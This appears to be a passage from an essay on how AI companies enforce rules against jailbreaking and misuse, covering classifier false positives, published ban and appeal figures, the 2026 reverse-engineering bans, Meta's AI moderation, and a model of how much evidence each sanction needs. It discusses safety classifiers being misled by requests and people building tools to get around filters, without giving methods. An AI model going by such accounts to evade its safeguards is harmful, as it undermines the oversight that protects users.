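But some mistakes repeat, as with the nurse. Suppose one in ten of the wrongly flagged customers does work that resembles the offence, and the detector flags them as reliably as it flags offenders. About 4,700 innocent customers would then get a second flag, and only 63% of those flagged twice would be offenders. Requiring more flags could never raise that share above about 64%, because each added requirement would exclude offenders and innocent professionals at the same rate.

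Anthropic warns in the documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, that penetration testing and even practice security contests trigger a safeguard "frequently, often on the first request" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*). The safeguard sends the request to an older model, and Anthropic tells customers that this is not a flag against their account. Cornelißen points out that the classifier assesses only the task, so it can't determine whether a customer owns the system he is examining. A security professional could therefore trigger the safeguard every day without breaking a rule.

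Adding more classifiers may help less than it seems. Anthropic can run several on the same conversation, each looking for a particular kind of harm, but all of them are versions of Claude, so a request that misleads one may well mislead another. A human reviewer who reads only that conversation could make the same mistake. More useful evidence comes from other sources, such as payment records, an advertisement for the seller's service, or the customer's own explanation.

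### Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals

Anthropic has published totals for four half-year periods. The last two columns follow from its figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
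| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic's detection may have become less accurate, its reviewers may have become more willing to grant appeals, or it may have begun banning more people for a type of violation that is easy to misidentify.

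The totals mix many kinds of ban. Anthropic's February and August 2025 reports mention only violations of the usage policy. The January and July 2026 reports add breaches of the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so the later totals may include bans that the earlier ones left out. Signing up from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude breaks a rule but doesn't bypass a safeguard.

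The number of wrongful bans is also unknown, because more than 96% of the people banned in early 2026 did not appeal. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved their ban, Anthropic wrongly banned about 42,000 people. If their bans were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, it wrongly banned 1.2 million. The higher figure is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal than a reseller who opened accounts in bulk. The true number could also be below 42,000, because reviewers may restore the account of someone who broke a rule but promises to stop. Reviewers may also reject appeals from people who did nothing wrong, which would make the true number higher.

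Anthropic could get a much better estimate by having fresh reviewers re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans. If 5% turned out to be wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take one person about a month. Separate samples for each kind of ban would show how often the company wrongly accuses people of jailbreaking.

Totals from other companies would also combine different kinds of violations. OpenAI's stated reasons for closing accounts range from sexual content to scams. In the forum thread *Account banned for using opencode, I didn't know*, a Google customer describes losing access to a coding service after connecting to it through a third-party tool. He said he had followed a YouTube video and hadn't known this broke the rules. Google may have been right about what he did, but he was not trying to get around a safety filter.

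Some mistakes would not appear in appeal figures. On 5 June 2026 OpenAI wrongly suspended a number of users and restored their accounts within about three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notice. Accounts restored in bulk would probably not count as successful appeals. Some people said the fix had missed them. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student wrote that he had lost his account in the same period and had been appealing for days without a reply.

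Another user, rvarella, complained in *Account Deactivated* that OpenAI was denying appeals without explanation despite the known fault. OpenAI's support staff confirmed the fault and told anyone still locked out to open a ticket. In a separate thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, support staff said they could not reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. If OpenAI wrongly rejected an appeal, its statistics would therefore count the mistaken ban as correct.

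### The reverse-engineering bans of autumn 2026

Reverse engineering means taking a finished product apart to work out how it operates. With software, this involves reading compiled code, which is slow for people but much easier with an AI agent. In autumn 2026, a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything let people reverse engineer products with Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that they installed new operating systems on smart TVs, removed advertising and revived gadgets that manufacturers had abandoned. Attackers also read compiled code to look for weaknesses, so the early steps of a repair and an attack can look the same.

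The first complaint in the timeline in *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* came on 12 October, from a user who said OpenAI had banned his four-year-old account after he tried the tool with Codex. On 23 October a security researcher known as log4j reported that OpenAI had banned him for "cyber abuse", which cost him about $500. He had been examining a Samsung TV and said he had never used OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Another developer received a "cyber abuse" warning after asking Codex for a security review of his own code.

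Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied to the complaints on 26 October. He called the blocks "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and promised a fix. On 3 November, log4j published an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" his account and restored it, 11 days after the ban. OpenAI did not mention reverse engineering or any policy change in the email, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

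OpenAI admitted one wrongful ban, and its engineer suggested there were more. Neither said how many accounts were involved, so the episode doesn't provide an error rate. The apology and Gogineni's explanation fit better with a classifier that misidentified owners as attackers than with Koebler's view that the blocks were a sign of big AI companies protecting other big companies.

When an activity suddenly becomes popular, a classifier can flag many more innocent people even if the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose it flags everyone who asks for help with compiled code, and that 100 attackers and 400 professionals do so in September. One in five of the people flagged is an attacker. If 10,000 hobbyists take up the activity in October, that share falls to less than one in a hundred. A company that tested its classifier in September wouldn't notice the change unless it kept checking.

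The people who got their accounts back may not be typical either. Log4j's ban had caused a public argument. In April 2026 Anthropic banned Peter Steinberger, the creator of a popular AI agent called OpenClaw, then restored his account after he complained online and an Anthropic engineer offered to help. According to *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude* (2026), it was unclear whether this offer led to the restoration.

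A developer who used OpenAI's ordinary appeal form had less success. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, by sergeykomlev, describes how he built a tool that let users of his company's software export their own records. About a day later, he received an automated "cyber abuse" warning. OpenAI rejected his appeal without saying which prompt had triggered the warning or which rule it broke, and told him that it was only a warning. That answer would be reasonable if the warning had no further effect, but if it counts towards a ban, OpenAI has to be as sure of it as of any other offence on his record.

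Anthropic's customers mostly met blocks on individual requests. Claude Code answered flagged requests with the older model and stayed on it until the user switched back. Cornelißen found that users had reported false positives while working on a 3D printer driver and an old video game. These users lost time and got weaker help, but they kept their accounts and credit. Anthropic had also told Claude Code not to recreate other people's games, but one of its employees explained in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* that this was to protect copyright.

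Blocks alone can drive people away. Matt Brown, a security researcher, said he was buying hardware to run models himself because the big companies' rules changed without warning. He had already used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. Koebler reported that others were leaving too. They had wanted to examine their own devices, so their departure made nobody safer and left the companies with fewer honest customers to learn from. Decomp.wtf's developer, however, closed the tool, which reconstructed game code, because other hobbyists objected, not because of blocks.

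### Wrongful bans at Meta

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would let AI make more of its decisions about accounts and appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes several bans that the New York Times investigated. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud and deception, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not ask for another review.

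Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, lost her Meta accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents and contacted its employees, but recovered the accounts only after a newspaper intervened. AI companies could make a similar mistake. If someone steals an API key and uses it for jailbreaking, the company may correctly detect the abuse but blame the key's owner.

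More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper raised, so those cases are poor evidence about the new tools.

The 13% reduction in mistakes is relative to human staff, so it doesn't show how often the new tools are wrong. They would get 8.7 decisions in 1,000 wrong if staff got 10 wrong, or 87 if staff got 100 wrong. If the figure refers to mistakes per decision, making 15% more decisions would bring Meta's total number of mistakes back to about its previous level.

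### How much proof each sanction needs

A wrongful ban can deprive a customer of much more than the subscription. Denis Kirev, a Ukrainian developer, told dev.ua that he woke up to find his product had stopped working because OpenAI had blocked his account (*OpenAI blocked the account of a Ukrainian developer*). The student who lost his account in June could no longer reach his experiment notes. Failing to stop someone who builds a tool to get around the filters can also do a lot of harm, because many people can use one tool.

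Let P be the probability that a customer is guilty, B the harm that a sanction prevents if he is, and C the harm it does if he is innocent. On average, the sanction does more good than harm if

P × B > (1 − P) × C

which is the same as

P > C / (B + C)

B and C should include only what the sanction adds to the next milder one. Here are some invented values for an ordinary violation:

| Sanction | Extra harm prevented if guilty (B) | Extra harm done if innocent (C) | Probability of guilt required |
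|---|---|---|---|
| Block the request | $20 | $1 | 5% |
| Suspend the account for a week | $200 | $100 | 33% |
| Ban permanently | $500 | $2,000 | 80% |

In the first example, a single flag was right 15% of the time, which is enough to block a request but not to suspend an account. Human review raised the figure to 63%, enough for a suspension. Only a second, independent flag raised it above the 80% needed for a permanent ban.

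Supporters of the strict view could object that B is far larger for a builder, but that assumes the ban keeps him out. If it does, and it prevents $10,000 of harm, the required probability falls to 17%, and the company could justify banning five innocent people for every builder. B may be much lower in practice, because a builder with false identities may be back the same day, while an honest customer who signs up under her own name stays banned.

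The company can also suspend the account while someone reviews the case. A builder can't use a suspended account, so banning him permanently before the review ends prevents almost no extra harm. This is true even when the danger is extreme. A 1% chance that a customer is working on a biological weapon could justify suspending him for a day, but the company should still find out whether he is a vaccine researcher before it closes his account permanently. OpenAI's block on a user's safety identifier is irreversible, so a later review can't undo it.

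Companies have an incentive to require too little proof, because most of the harm from a wrongful ban falls on the customer. If a company counted only the lost $20 subscription as C, the harm from a wrongful ban, it would permanently ban people who were 4% likely to be guilty, instead of requiring 80%. Customers' legal rights to an explanation and an appeal make it harder for companies to ignore the rest of the harm.

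Lawsuits and reports to police require evidence about the person as well as the account. If Microsoft had looked only at whose keys the Storm-2139 network was using, the obvious suspects would have been the customers the network stole them from. American civil courts usually require that a claim be more likely true than not. A company should generally be surer than that before it sues, because a defendant can spend a great deal on lawyers even if he wins.

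Before banning the doctoral student, a company would need evidence that she had not acted in good faith. Greater certainty about what her prompts were would not protect her, because she did send jailbreaks.
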